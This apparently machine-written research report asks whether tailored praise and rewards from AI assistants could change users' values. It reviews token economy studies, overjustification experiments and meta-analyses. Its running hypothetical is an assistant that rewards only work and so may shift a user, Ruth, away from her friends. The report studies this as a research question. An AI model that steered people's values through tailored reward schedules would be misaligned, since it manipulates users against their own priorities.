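# How AI assistants could reshape what users value through small tailored rewards

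## What does it mean for a reward to change someone's values?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that people talk to for help with writing, planning, studying or deciding. An assistant can also give its user small rewards, such as praise, points, streaks or badges. These rewards are tailored when the assistant fits their wording and timing to one person. A single reward hardly matters, but a daily user may receive thousands. Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether a stream of rewards only steers what people do while it lasts or also gradually changes what they care about.

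Suppose Ruth plans her working days with an AI assistant. Every evening it reviews the tasks she finished and praises her for them in some detail. It never mentions the time she spends with friends. A year later, she works two evenings a week that she used to keep for dinners. What would have to be true for us to say that her values had changed?

We can't tell from the diary alone whether Ruth's values have changed, because several explanations would produce the same two working evenings. She may work late because she enjoys the praise and wants more of it. She may open the laptop after supper without thinking. Her friends may have moved away, or her employer may have promoted her. Or getting things done may now matter more to her, relative to friendship, than it did a year ago. Only this last explanation involves a change in her values.

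### Rewards, contingencies and schedules

A reward is something a person gets for an action and would like to get again, such as a compliment on a finished report. The contingency is the rule for what the person must do to get the reward, such as "praise comes after five finished tasks." Ruth's assistant rewards only finished tasks, so she gets no reward for having dinner with friends. Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, without a separate reward, as Ruth does when she goes to dinner because she likes the company.

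A reward schedule is the timing of rewards, such as after every finished task, every Friday, or at unpredictable times. The schedule can affect what kind of behaviour a reward produces. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food pellets while a 30-second tone was on. Some rats could earn a pellet during every tone, others during only half of the tones. The experimenters then put the rats off the pellets by pairing the pellets with a drug that caused sickness. When the rats could press the lever again, with no food coming, those from the half-the-time group pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellet. Rats from the every-time group kept pressing as before, even though they no longer wanted the food. Bouton proposes that an animal stops paying attention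 to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable.

Praise every evening looks more like the predictable schedule. Experiments on rats are weak evidence about Ruth, and even in the rats the difference vanished when the signal was the lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone. But the method does carry over. Spoiling the reward and seeing whether the behaviour continues shows whether the reward was still the reason for it.

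### Behaviour, habit, preference and value

A habit is a behaviour that a familiar setting triggers directly, whatever the person wants at the time. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) trace habits to repeated, rewarded action in a stable setting, and argue that once a habit has formed, it can continue without the goal that started it. In one study they cite, people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it regardless of how they framed their intentions. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes regular popcorn eaters at the cinema who told researchers they disliked a stale batch, but ate as much of it as they would have eaten of a fresh one.

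A preference ranks one thing above another, and people hold preferences of several sorts at once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, sort them into four layers:

- Short-term wants are immediate urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Ruth wants the small lift of the evening praise.
- Instrumental goals are means to something else. She wants to finish the report because it may bring a promotion.
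- Identity covers longer commitments about what sort of person to be. She thinks of herself as someone who delivers.
- Values are the abstract concerns behind many different choices, such as achievement, security or the welfare of people close to her.

The layers can conflict. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a person chases income to support a family, and the extra work then cuts into family life. Layers can also change independently, which makes Ruth's case hard to interpret. Praise clearly affects her short-term wants, but a change in those wants is not evidence that her values have changed.

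The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that most researchers in this area use. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, two of which matter for Ruth's case. First, values apply across situations, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns one particular action or object. Second, people rank their values, and how they act depends on the trade-off between them. Achievement and benevolence (care for the people one is close to) are opposed in his scheme, so pursuing one often means giving up some of the other. A person's values can therefore change without any value appearing or vanishing. Ruth could care about her friends as much as ever, but her values would have changed in this sense if she now put achievement first where she used to put friendship first.

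In this report, a value is a lasting concern that guides a person's choices in many settings and that they give as their own reason for those choices. Each part of this definition gives us a way to test whether a reward has changed someone's values.

### Three signs of a changed value

A change in values should outlast the reward that produced it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) show that measuring too early can mislead. For each of three personal dilemmas, 200 American adults wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and barred the model from recommending anything. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text. The three groups that talked moved towards personal concerns by 0.37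 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers, mostly because they rated self-enhancement (achievement and power) higher. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the gap had almost disappeared. The study didn't test rewards, but a researcher who had stopped after the second questionnaire would have reported that chatbots change people's values, and one who tested Ruth ten minutes after her evening praise could make the same mistake.

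The literature gives little help on how long a change must last to count as a change in values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change values. They generally found small to medium effects, but only two of the studies covered could show how long a change lasted. In one, a half-hour exercise on the importance of caring for others still had an effect four weeks later. In the other, people imagined the pleasure of living up to each of their values, and after three months the increase survived for only three of those values. The review also describes a theory that the effects of brief cues wear off unless the cues are repeated, while gradual, repeated events are more likely to produce a lasting change. Daily praise fits the second description, but none of the 25 experiments tested a long run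 of rewards, so for now the theory is only a reason to investigate whether such praise changes values.

Habits also outlast rewards, so persistence alone can't show that someone's values have changed. The change must also spread to settings where nobody rewards it. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples of values that may matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics, with family or with strangers. Habits tend to be more tied to the setting where they were learned. Bouton's rats pressed the lever less when moved to a different box. If Ruth's values have changed, the change should show on holiday, with the assistant switched off, when a friend asks for help moving house on a Saturday she had meant to spend getting ahead.

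Another reason to look outside the rewarded setting is that people behave differently when whoever gives the approval can see them. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person goes along to win a reward or approval, and the new behaviour tends to appear only when the other party can observe it. In identification, a person goes along to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and the behaviour appears when that relationship is on their mind. In internalization, a person accepts the influence because it fits their own values, and the behaviour appears wherever those values are relevant. Because the assistant logs every task Ruth finishes, whatever she does inside the log may be compliance.

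The last requirement is that the person gives the changed concern as their own reason. Without it, a compulsion that followed Ruth from place to place would count as a value. The popcorn eaters don't meet this requirement, because they kept eating popcorn they said they disliked. Kanwal and Tran include a similar condition, reflective endorsement, which is met when people look back from where they have ended up and still support the path that took them there. This has an obvious weakness as a safeguard, because the praise may have shaped Ruth by the time she looks back. Her endorsement is evidence that the value is now hers, but it doesn't show whether the change was good for her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the reverse worry, that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

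Asking Ruth what she values is not enough, partly because stated priorities can be a poor guide to what people respond to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had stated how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and had then rated 29,347 answers. Features not covered in the survey, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the seven qualities did. People are also seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions; according to Schwartz, they become aware of them mainly when an action sets two values against each other. Asking Ruth about the conflict between the report and the friend's removal van will probably reveal more than asking what she values in general, but her answer still needs to be considered alongside the other two signs.

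### How a reward could get that far

Rewards can change someone's values in at least five ways, and more than one can happen at once. Reinforcement strengthens the link between a situation and a response with each reward, which forms a habit and perhaps, with time, the basis for a value. Inference occurs when Ruth notices how often she picks work over dinner and concludes that work must be what she cares about. Social approval leads her to adopt the standard behind the praise, to win or keep the good opinion of the assistant she talks to every day. Exposure changes her values when she spends extra hours on the work and finds that she likes it, as she would have if something other than praise had kept her at the desk. Replacement occurs when the count of finished tasks replaces her fuller idea of a good day's work, a process the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

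The routes should lead to different outcomes when the praise ends. Someone who came to like the work through exposure should no longer need the assistant, while someone working for its good opinion still would.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim that rewards direct behaviour while they last is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that they alter what people care about.

Economists draw a similar distinction. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, separate state-dependent preferences, which vary with a person's situation, from endogenous preferences, which a person acquires and keeps. They give their own diets as an example. Both ate far more pasta after moving to Italy. If they returned to potatoes once back in Bogotá or Santa Fe, their taste for pasta had depended on being in Italy, but if they kept eating pasta, their preferences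 had changed.

They also put the state-dependent case into a formula. A person decides how much to contribute to a shared project, and an authority pays a subsidy $s$ on each unit contributed. The person's values add a further motive $v$ to each unit:

$$v = \lambda_0\,(1 + \mathbf{1}_{s>0}\,\lambda_c + s\,\lambda_m)$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the strength of the person's values without a subsidy. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s>0}$ is one if there is any subsidy and zero otherwise, so $\lambda_c$ is the effect of having a subsidy at all, and $\lambda_m$ is the effect of making it larger. Either can be negative, in which case paying people weakens the motive they already had. When the subsidy ends, both extra terms disappear and $v$ returns to $\lambda_0$, however long the subsidy ran. So a reward can change how strongly a value motivates someone, even for years, without changing the underlying value.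 This is only the weak claim; on the strong claim, the reward changes $\lambda_0$ itself.

Evidence for the weak claim is fairly easy to get. Behaviour should follow whatever earns the reward, and fall off when the reward stops or the rule for earning it changes. If Ruth's assistant started praising dinners with friends and she promptly stopped working in the evenings, the weak claim would be enough to explain the change.

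Supporting the strong claim requires finding all three signs in the same people, well after the rewards have ended, and comparing those people with similar people who never had the rewards, since jobs and friendships change over a year in any case. The evidence researchers most often have is behaviour that continues after the reward ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat this as consistent with changed preferences, but add that other explanations are generally possible too. They also point out that a brief experiment is unlikely to capture the slow learning by which people acquire new preferences. *Value incoherence precedes value change* notes that adult values move slowly, and some recorded changes have later reversed. A two-week study of praise is therefore weak evidence about the strong claim, and about equally weak whether or not it finds a shift in values at the end.

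The weak claim would still matter to Ruth if the praise never stopped. Token programmes and laboratory studies end on a set date, but an assistant can keep praising her for as long as she uses it. Even if her old values returned within a week of her giving it up, her friends might have stopped inviting her after several years of her saying no.

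## What happened in token economies when the tokens stopped?

In a token economy, people earn tokens for specified behaviour and later exchange them for things they want. Hospitals, schools, prisons and clinics have run such programmes since the 1960s, and researchers sometimes kept measuring the behaviour after the tokens stopped. These measurements directly test for the first sign of a changed value, which is that the change outlasts the reward.

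### How a token economy works

The programme that launched token economies ran on a ward in a mental hospital. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, wanted patients to do more of what they needed to get by there, such as looking after themselves and doing jobs. They defined each target behaviour precisely enough for the ward attendants to run the programme. A patient who did one of these things earned a token, which was useless in itself but bridged the delay before the reward. Patients could exchange their tokens three times a day for cigarettes, snacks or passes to leave the site (Hackenberg, 2018, *Token reinforcement*). Ayllon and Azrin chose the rewards by observing what patients did most when free to choose.

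*Token Economy* (2017), a review of how researchers describe these programmes, breaks them into six parts: the target behaviour, the token, the things it buys, and three reward schedules. The schedules set how much behaviour earns a token, when people can exchange tokens, and how many tokens each thing costs. Staff can adjust any of these schedules gradually, which became important once they wanted to wean people off the tokens.

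### When staff withdrew the tokens

In six experiments on the ward, Ayllon and Azrin stopped the rewards and then brought them back. The rewarded behaviour fell considerably when the rewards stopped and rose again immediately when they returned. They concluded that the procedures worked for as long as they were in effect. This is what the weak claim predicts. The patients were working for the cigarettes and the passes, and there is no sign that the work itself had come to matter to them.

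The experiments are weaker evidence against the strong claim than they look. Ayllon and Azrin stopped and restarted the rewards to prove that the rewards caused the behaviour, so they needed it to fall when the rewards stopped. If patients had carried on regardless, a sceptic could have said that they were simply getting better. Researchers using this design have little reason to test whether an effect might last under other conditions. There is also little in ward chores that a person could come to care about for long, whereas Ruth already sees the work her assistant praises as part of who she is.

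Losing the improvements when the tokens stopped was a practical problem for therapists. Kazdin (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes working part-time as a student at a facility for people with emotional and intellectual disabilities, where the task was to prepare adults for life in the community without tokens. The difficulty of making improvements last was one of the problems Kazdin and Richard Bootzin discussed in their 1972 review of the field. Kazdin wrote a book on token economies about five years later, by which time, in Kazdin's view, research had greatly clarified the problems the review raised.

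There is less doubt that tokens change behaviour while people are still receiving them. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on learning and autism therapy, cites meta-analyses that found large effects in ordinary and special-needs classrooms. It also cites an evaluation that found the underlying studies too weak in method to recommend token economies as a best practice. In another review it cites, only 18 of 96 published studies described every part of the programme fully enough for others to repeat it. Missing details about schedules make it hard to work out why an effect lasted in one classroom but not another.

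### How therapists tried to make the effects last

A search for research on maintaining the gains from token economies found 697 articles, of which 37 were suitable for review. In those studies, researchers mostly used three strategies: making the tokens scarcer or slower to arrive, replacing them with praise, and teaching people to track their own behaviour.

In *Evaluating Technology-Based Self-Monitoring of Performance with Differential Reinforcement for Students with Disabilities*, pupils used a device to monitor their own work and earned rewards for finishing tasks. Once each pupil was reliably finishing every task, the researchers delayed the reward by 45 to 60 minutes, until the end of the lesson. They considered this fading of the reward complete when the improvement had held for at least three sessions in a row. Because the pupils still got a reward, the result shows that they could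 tolerate a delay, but not what they would have done with no reward at all.

Replacing tokens with praise requires someone who will keep giving it. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*, a review of ways to teach children skills such as helping, reports that the most common way to make the skills last was to rely on other people's natural responses to reinforce them. In one example, researchers taught classmates to praise a child for using the skills, because children seldom do this unprompted. In one study of preschool play, most reactions to prosocial behaviour were neutral or negative.

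In 1972, Kaufman and O'Leary tried self-monitoring with disruptive teenagers at a psychiatric hospital's school (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *School & Classroom*). Tokens had reduced disruption and improved reading, whether pupils earned them for behaving well or lost them for behaving badly. The researchers then had the pupils rate their own behaviour instead of withdrawing the tokens abruptly, and disruption stayed low. The pupils could evidently take over the judging, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved without any scheme.

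Across the 37 articles, combinations of strategies worked best. Most of these combinations gradually reduced the tokens and shifted to praise or self-management. Praise and self-monitoring featured in 70% of the studies that combined strategies, but that figure doesn't measure how often they succeeded. Very few studies have compared the strategies directly, so it isn't clear which part of a combination makes it effective.

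Fitting the tokens to the individual may also help the effects last, but the evidence is thin. *Persistence of treatment effects in token economies informed by dimensions of reinforcement*, a doctoral thesis, describes token economies built around the preferences of three primary school pupils. All three behaved better and completed more tasks. There was no robust lasting effect after the tokens stopped, though two pupils showed a small one.

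When an effect lasts after tokens are carefully faded out, another reward has usually replaced them, so the person's values may not have changed. A boy who shares his toys because his classmates now praise him for it is still responding to a reward, and he might stop if he changed schools. A person who monitors their own conduct against a standard when nobody is watching has gone some way towards making that standard theirs, but people can also keep score of things they don't much care about. To find out whether the person values the behaviour, a researcher would have to see what they do where there is no score to keep, and ask them why they do it. The token studies described here measured behaviour but not people's reasons for it.

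### Payments for healthy behaviour

Unlike Ayllon and Azrin's experiments, trials that pay people to look after their health often include a separate group that never gets the reward.

Studies of paying people to exercise have had conflicting results. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) describes an experiment in which college students who had been paid to go to the gym still went more often than the comparison group after the payments ended, which the experimenters attributed to habit. In another gym study, cited in *Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Czaicki, Dow and colleagues, 2018), attendance dropped after the payments ended, but not below its starting level or that of the comparison group. A drop below the starting level would suggest that the reward had done damage, a possibility that Greene, Sternberg and Lepper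 tested in a classroom token economy in 1976. *Engagement in Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Boucher, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports that paying people who used activity trackers made them more active at first, but the gains then faded. Boucher, Ward and colleagues worked for the maker of a mental health app and had an interest in finding out whether payments keep users.

Payments to stop smoking had similarly mixed results. Promberger and Marteau cite a review of 19 trials in which more people quit while the money was on offer, but the paid and unpaid groups no longer differed at follow-up. In the largest trial, however, the paid group still had more quitters at 15 months. In nine weight-loss trials, the groups didn't differ at follow-up either.

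The most encouraging results on lasting change come from addiction treatment. In contingency management, clinics give patients vouchers or prizes for meeting a goal, such as a drug-free urine sample. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a Canadian trial of the method, cites a meta-analysis in which these patients were more likely to be abstinent a year afterwards than patients who had received other treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy. This is good evidence that the behaviour can last, but it doesn't clearly show a change in values. Many people who enter treatment already want to stop, and the vouchers may have helped them do it.

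A trial with children comes closer to measuring a change in what people like. Promberger and Marteau describe how researchers gave children repeated tastes of a vegetable, rewarding some with stickers and some with praise, and followed them for up to three months. The sticker group ate the most. But they liked the vegetable no more than children who had tasted it without stickers, and both liked it more than children in the comparison group. Repeated tasting seems to have made the children like the vegetable more, while the stickers made them eat more of it. This fits the exposure route, though liking a vegetable is very different from holding a value.

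### The Tanzanian trial

Czaicki and colleagues asked people for their reasons. Their data came from a trial in Tanzania that randomly assigned 805 adults with HIV, who were short of food and had recently started medication, to three groups. All three groups received nutritional assessment and counselling. Two could also receive food or cash worth about $11 a month, for up to six months, if they kept their clinic appointments.

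At the start, after six months and after a year, patients rated five statements about why they took their medicine, for instance that doing so was consistent with their life goals. Scores ran from 1 to 3, with higher scores meaning that the reasons were more their own. Among the 469 patients in the analysis, the average was 2.79 at the start, 2.91 at six months and 2.95 at a year, half a year after the rewards had ended. The rise was similar whatever the patients had received:

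| Group | Rise after 6 months | Rise after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Cash | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Patients' own reasons for treatment grew stronger by about as much in the third group, which received no rewards, as in the groups that did, and the differences between the groups were well within what chance could produce. Without the third group, the increase could easily have been taken as evidence that the rewards had led patients to adopt the treatment as their own.

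The trial can't rule out an effect in either direction. Many patients' scores started so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise, and only 45 people in the unrewarded group answered at six months and 32 at a year. The trial was also unlikely to show new values forming, since people who have just begun HIV treatment already have good reason to care about it.

At six months, both rewarded groups took their medicine and stayed in care more reliably than the comparison group, and the cash group was still ahead at a year. So the behaviour outlasted the reward in the cash group, even though those patients' stated reasons were no different from the other groups'. Czaicki and colleagues suggest that the transfers mainly removed financial obstacles to getting to the clinic. If they had measured only attendance, the trial would have looked like much better evidence for the strong claim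 than it is.

### What is different about an assistant

An assistant can keep giving rewards indefinitely, so the return to earlier behaviour that Ayllon and Azrin saw might never happen. But its praise might become less effective. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, a paper on medication for opioid addiction, notes that shorter reward programmes have shown larger effects, which could mean that rewards weaken over time. This compares different programmes, so differences in the patients or the rewards may also explain the larger effects.

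Ruth can also close the app whenever she likes, whereas the patients on the ward depended on the programme for cigarettes and trips out. This limits the pressure an assistant can put on her, but it makes the assistant's effects harder to study, because people who find the praise irritating will tend to leave and those who stay will be the ones who respond to it. Boucher and colleagues knew of no research on how payments from digital health programmes affect people's motivation, or on what happens when the programmes reduce or stop them.

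The last difference is that an assistant's points and compliments usually can't be exchanged for anything. Patients on the ward valued tokens because they could exchange them for cigarettes and passes. Points that can't be exchanged have to matter for some other reason, perhaps because they show Ruth that she did well or because she enjoys the approval. In this respect her assistant resembles the later stages of a token programme, after therapists have moved people on to praise and self-monitoring. Every evening she gets praise and a record of what she has finished, which are what therapists most often used to make an effect last. The rapid fall on Ayllon and Azrin's ward may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if she stopped using the assistant.

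However, classmates who have learned to praise a child are still there after the tokens stop, whereas Ruth would lose the praise and the record together. Other people, such as her employer, might still praise her for the extra evenings. If she kept working late without the assistant, a researcher would have to rule out the employer's praise as the cause before concluding that her values had changed.

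## When does a reward weaken or strengthen interest in the activity itself?

The patients on Ayllon and Azrin's ward probably had little interest in their chores for the tokens to reduce, but Ruth cared about her work before any assistant praised it. Rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can leave them less interested in it afterwards, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Other rewards, particularly praise, seem to increase interest. So before asking whether a year of praise could make Ruth care more about work than about her friends, we need to know whether it would increase or reduce her interest in the work.

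### The first experiments

In 1970, most psychologists who studied learning expected a rewarded behaviour to gradually return to its old level once the reward stopped. Edward Deci suspected that it could fall below that level if people already enjoyed the activity. In the first experiment in Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), 24 students each came for three sessions with Soma, a puzzle in which people fit blocks together to match a drawing. Halfway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles instead of reading the magazines. In the second session, Deci paid one group a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, that group learned that the money had run out.

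Between the first session and the third, the free time paid students spent on the puzzles fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the unpaid students, according to a later account by Lavorata. The result was only marginally significant. Even Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, a sympathetic history of this research, concede that a journal would very likely reject Deci's paper today. His second experiment is weaker still. It involved eight headline writers on a student newspaper, and Deci measured their interest by how fast they wrote.

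In the third experiment, Deci replaced the money with praise, telling students they had done very well on a puzzle that many others had failed to finish. These students continued to spend about as much of their free time on the puzzles, while students who received no praise spent less.

Researchers still use Deci's measure, which records what people do when they expect no reward and believe nobody is watching. This rules out the kind of compliance that Kelman described. Ruth would face a larger version of the same test on holiday with the assistant switched off.

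Lepper, Greene and Nisbett tried something similar with nursery school children in 1973. They picked the half of the children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity and divided them into three groups. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave the second the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the third nothing. Two weeks later they put the drawing materials back in the classroom. The children who had been promised the certificate spent less time drawing than either of the other groups. The surprise certificate did not reduce the children's interest, so the drop must have come from drawing in order to get a certificate rather than from receiving one.

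### A token economy for mathematics

Both experiments were short, and some behaviourists argued that the damage wouldn't appear in a real token economy, where people earn rewards repeatedly. In *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976) tested this by setting one up in two classrooms of an American elementary school. For an hour a day, 44 pupils could choose among four mathematics activities: pegboards with rubber bands, counting blocks, shapes to sort, and tangram puzzles. For the first 13 school days the researchers only recorded how long each child spent on each activity.

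They then assigned the children at random to four groups of 11. For the next 13 days, children in three of the groups earned credit towards the school's certificates and trophies for every three hours they spent on two target activities. The targets were the two activities each child had played with most in the high-interest group, and the two they had played with least in the low-interest group. Children in the choice group picked their own. The control group earned the same credit for time on any of the four activities, so comparing it with the other groups isolates the effect of tying a reward to particular activities. The teachers didn't know which group each child was in. The researchers then announced that the credit had to stop because other pupils thought it unfair, and they kept recording for another 13 days.

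The table gives the average minutes per day on the target activities. The control rows cover the matching activities, such as the two each control child had played with least.

| Group | Before the credit | During the credit | After the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-interest | 19.3 | 25.6 | 14.7 |
| Matching controls | 17.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Choice | 14.5 | 21.9 | 6.8 |
| Matching controls | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
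| Low-interest | 6.7 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| Matching controls | 6.1 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

The credit worked while it was offered. Once it ended, the choice group and the low-interest group spent far less time on their targets than the controls did, while the high-interest group spent about as much time as the controls.

Part of the explanation is that the controls, of their own accord, gradually spent less time on their favourite activities and more on the ones they had neglected. The low-interest children's time fell from 6.7 minutes to 3.5, a drop too small to be statistically significant. But the controls' time on their neglected activities nearly doubled, and the low-interest children's didn't, so the credit may have stopped an interest from growing. The controls' shift away from their favourites may also have hidden an effect in the high-interest group, whose time fell by about as much. Greene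 and colleagues point to a 1973 study by Colvin in which children who liked art earned tokens for using their preferred materials. In that study the comparison group's preferences didn't change, and the tokens did reduce the time children later spent with the materials.

The choice group had the clearest loss, with its time falling to less than half its starting level. Greene and colleagues suspect the procedure was responsible. They had asked these children to think about which activities they wanted to earn credit for, write the answer down and hand it in. That would have made it obvious to the children that they were now doing the activity for the credit.

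The data showed no sign that the children who had spent the longest on their target activities dropped them the most, as would be expected if they had simply grown tired of them. Total time on the four mathematics activities stayed about the same, so the children had moved to the ones that had earned them nothing. With 11 children in a group, the exact minutes deserve little weight, but the result shows that many small rewards, and not just one, can have an overjustification effect.

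### Two explanations for the loss of interest

Greene and colleagues' explanation draws on self-perception theory, the idea that people work out their own motives partly as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. A child who draws with no certificate on offer can conclude that she likes drawing, but one who draws to get a certificate already has a sufficient explanation for what she is doing, and may conclude that the drawing itself doesn't interest her much. Ruth might come to believe that she loves work by the same kind of inference from her late evenings, but the more obvious the reward, the less she can infer from them about what she cares about.

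Deci and Richard Ryan developed a different explanation, cognitive evaluation theory. They argue that people's interest in an activity depends on feeling competent at it and feeling that they are doing it by choice. A reward is controlling to the extent that people feel it as pressure to behave in a certain way, which weakens their sense of choice and reduces their interest. It is informational to the extent that people take it as a sign that they are good at something, which increases their interest. The net effect depends on which aspect is more prominent.

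Both accounts predict that an expected certificate should reduce the nursery school children's interest and a surprise one shouldn't, but they disagree about the effect of choice. Under cognitive evaluation theory, letting people choose should protect their interest, and Ryan and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could pick which one. Self-perception theory predicts that choosing what to earn credit for should reduce interest further, because it draws attention to the credit. The pupils in Greene and colleagues' choice group lost the most interest, which favours self-perception theory, although picking which activity will earn credit is a limited kind of choice.

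The effect of tone of voice favours cognitive evaluation theory over self-perception theory. According to cognitive evaluation theory, the same compliment can strengthen or weaken interest in an activity, depending on whether it comes across as information or as pressure. A self-perception theorist could explain this difference afterwards, but would have had less reason to predict it.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the loss of interest is what researchers call a contrast effect. After a period of earning rewards, people may find the same activity dull without them. If that were the whole explanation, the loss of interest should fade as the memory of the rewards does.

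### What 128 experiments found

By the end of the 1990s there were enough experiments to test these ideas together. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 of them in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). To compare experiments that had used different tasks, they turned each result into a standard measure, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{rewarded}} - M_{\text{unrewarded}}}{s}$$

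The two $M$s are the average scores of the rewarded and unrewarded groups after the rewards had ended, and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. A negative $d$ means the rewarded people ended up less interested on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group, and a $d$ of +0.33 puts them at about the 63rd. These effects are modest, so even with a $d$ of −0.40, many rewarded people are still more interested than many unrewarded ones.

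The table sorts rewards by what people had to do to get them. "Tangible" rewards include money, prizes, and symbolic awards such as certificates. An asterisk marks a result that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Reward | Free-choice behaviour | Interest people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33* | +0.31* |
| Tangible, unexpected | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Tangible, not tied to doing the task | −0.14 | +0.21 |
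| Tangible, for working on the task (engagement-contingent) | −0.40* | −0.15* |
| Tangible, for finishing the task (completion-contingent) | −0.36* | −0.17* |
| Tangible, for doing the task well (performance-contingent) | −0.28* | −0.01 |

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) estimated the effect of completion-contingent rewards at −0.44 after removing an outlier.

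The two columns show that tangible rewards changed what people did much more than what they said about it. In the studies that rewarded good performance, people later chose the activity less often but reported about as much interest as anyone else. This matters for studying an assistant's users, because a survey asking Ruth whether she still enjoys her work might miss a change that was obvious from how she spent a free afternoon.

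Praise increased interest on average, but not all praise did. In five experiments that varied how praise was given, informational praise increased interest ($d$ = +0.66) and controlling praise reduced it ($d$ = −0.44). In cognitive evaluation theory, praise is controlling when the person giving it is pressing people to think, feel or behave in a particular way, as when a teacher praises pupils mainly to get them to do what the teacher wants. The difference between the two kinds of praise supports the theory, but five experiments are limited evidence.

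Rewards had less favorable effects on children's interest than on college students'. Praise increased students' free-choice interest ($d$ = +0.43), but its effect on children was smaller (+0.11) and could easily be due to chance. Tangible rewards for working on a task reduced interest about twice as much in children (−0.43) as in students (−0.21). Rewards that motivate adults may therefore not motivate children, which matters for anyone designing an assistant for schools.

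The largest loss of interest in the analysis ($d$ = −0.88) came from six studies in which rewards depended on performance and some people got less than the full amount. In most experiments on performance-based rewards, everyone receives the full reward, as if they had all done very well. Real scoring systems don't give everyone the full reward, so Deci and colleagues argue that laboratory research underestimates the harm.

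They also found that, for children given tangible rewards, the loss was about the same whether researchers measured it immediately, a few days later or at least a week later, with $d$ between −0.40 and −0.53. If anything, it was largest after a week or more. That counts against contrast as the whole explanation, though a week is short compared with the months or years people use an assistant.

### The dispute over the evidence

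In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a much milder conclusion from about 100 experiments. They found only one small negative effect and told teachers there was no reason to resist incentive schemes. In *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), Eisenberger and Cameron wrote that rewards do harm only under highly restricted conditions that are easy to avoid. When critics objected, Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that anyone who doubted the result was free to reanalyse the data, which the 1999 meta-analysis did.

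In a study-by-study critique, Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, included some measurements taken while the rewards were still on offer, and used some unsuitable comparison groups. In one of these groups, an adult sat alone with a young child, avoided eye contact and ignored the child's attempts to interact. Children treated this way showed little enthusiasm for the activity, which made the rewarded children look keen by comparison. The researchers who ran that experiment had themselves called the group an inappropriate comparison.

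Leaving out dull tasks can't explain the whole disagreement, because every negative effect on behaviour remained when Deci and colleagues put them back into the analysis. Promberger and Marteau, who belonged to neither camp, attribute the different conclusions largely to decisions about which studies to include and which differences between them to examine.

Despite the tone of their exchange, the two sides agree on several points. Cameron and Pierce accept that promising people a tangible reward for an activity, regardless of how well they do it, does some harm. Deci and colleagues accept that praise usually helps, that surprise rewards are harmless and that rewards don't reduce interest in tasks people already found dull. In experiments that directly compared the two kinds of task, tangible rewards had an effect size ($d$) of −0.68 for interesting tasks and +0.18 for dull ones, though the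 effect for dull tasks was not statistically significant.

The two groups still disagree about rewards for doing well. Cameron and Pierce found no negative effect across ten studies of such rewards, whereas Deci and colleagues found a negative effect ($d$ = −0.28) across 32. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, report that a later meta-analysis by Cameron's group found that these rewards either increased interest or made no difference. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that this meta-analysis seemed to repeat earlier errors. Both groups had theories to defend, and their figures are hardest to reconcile on this point.

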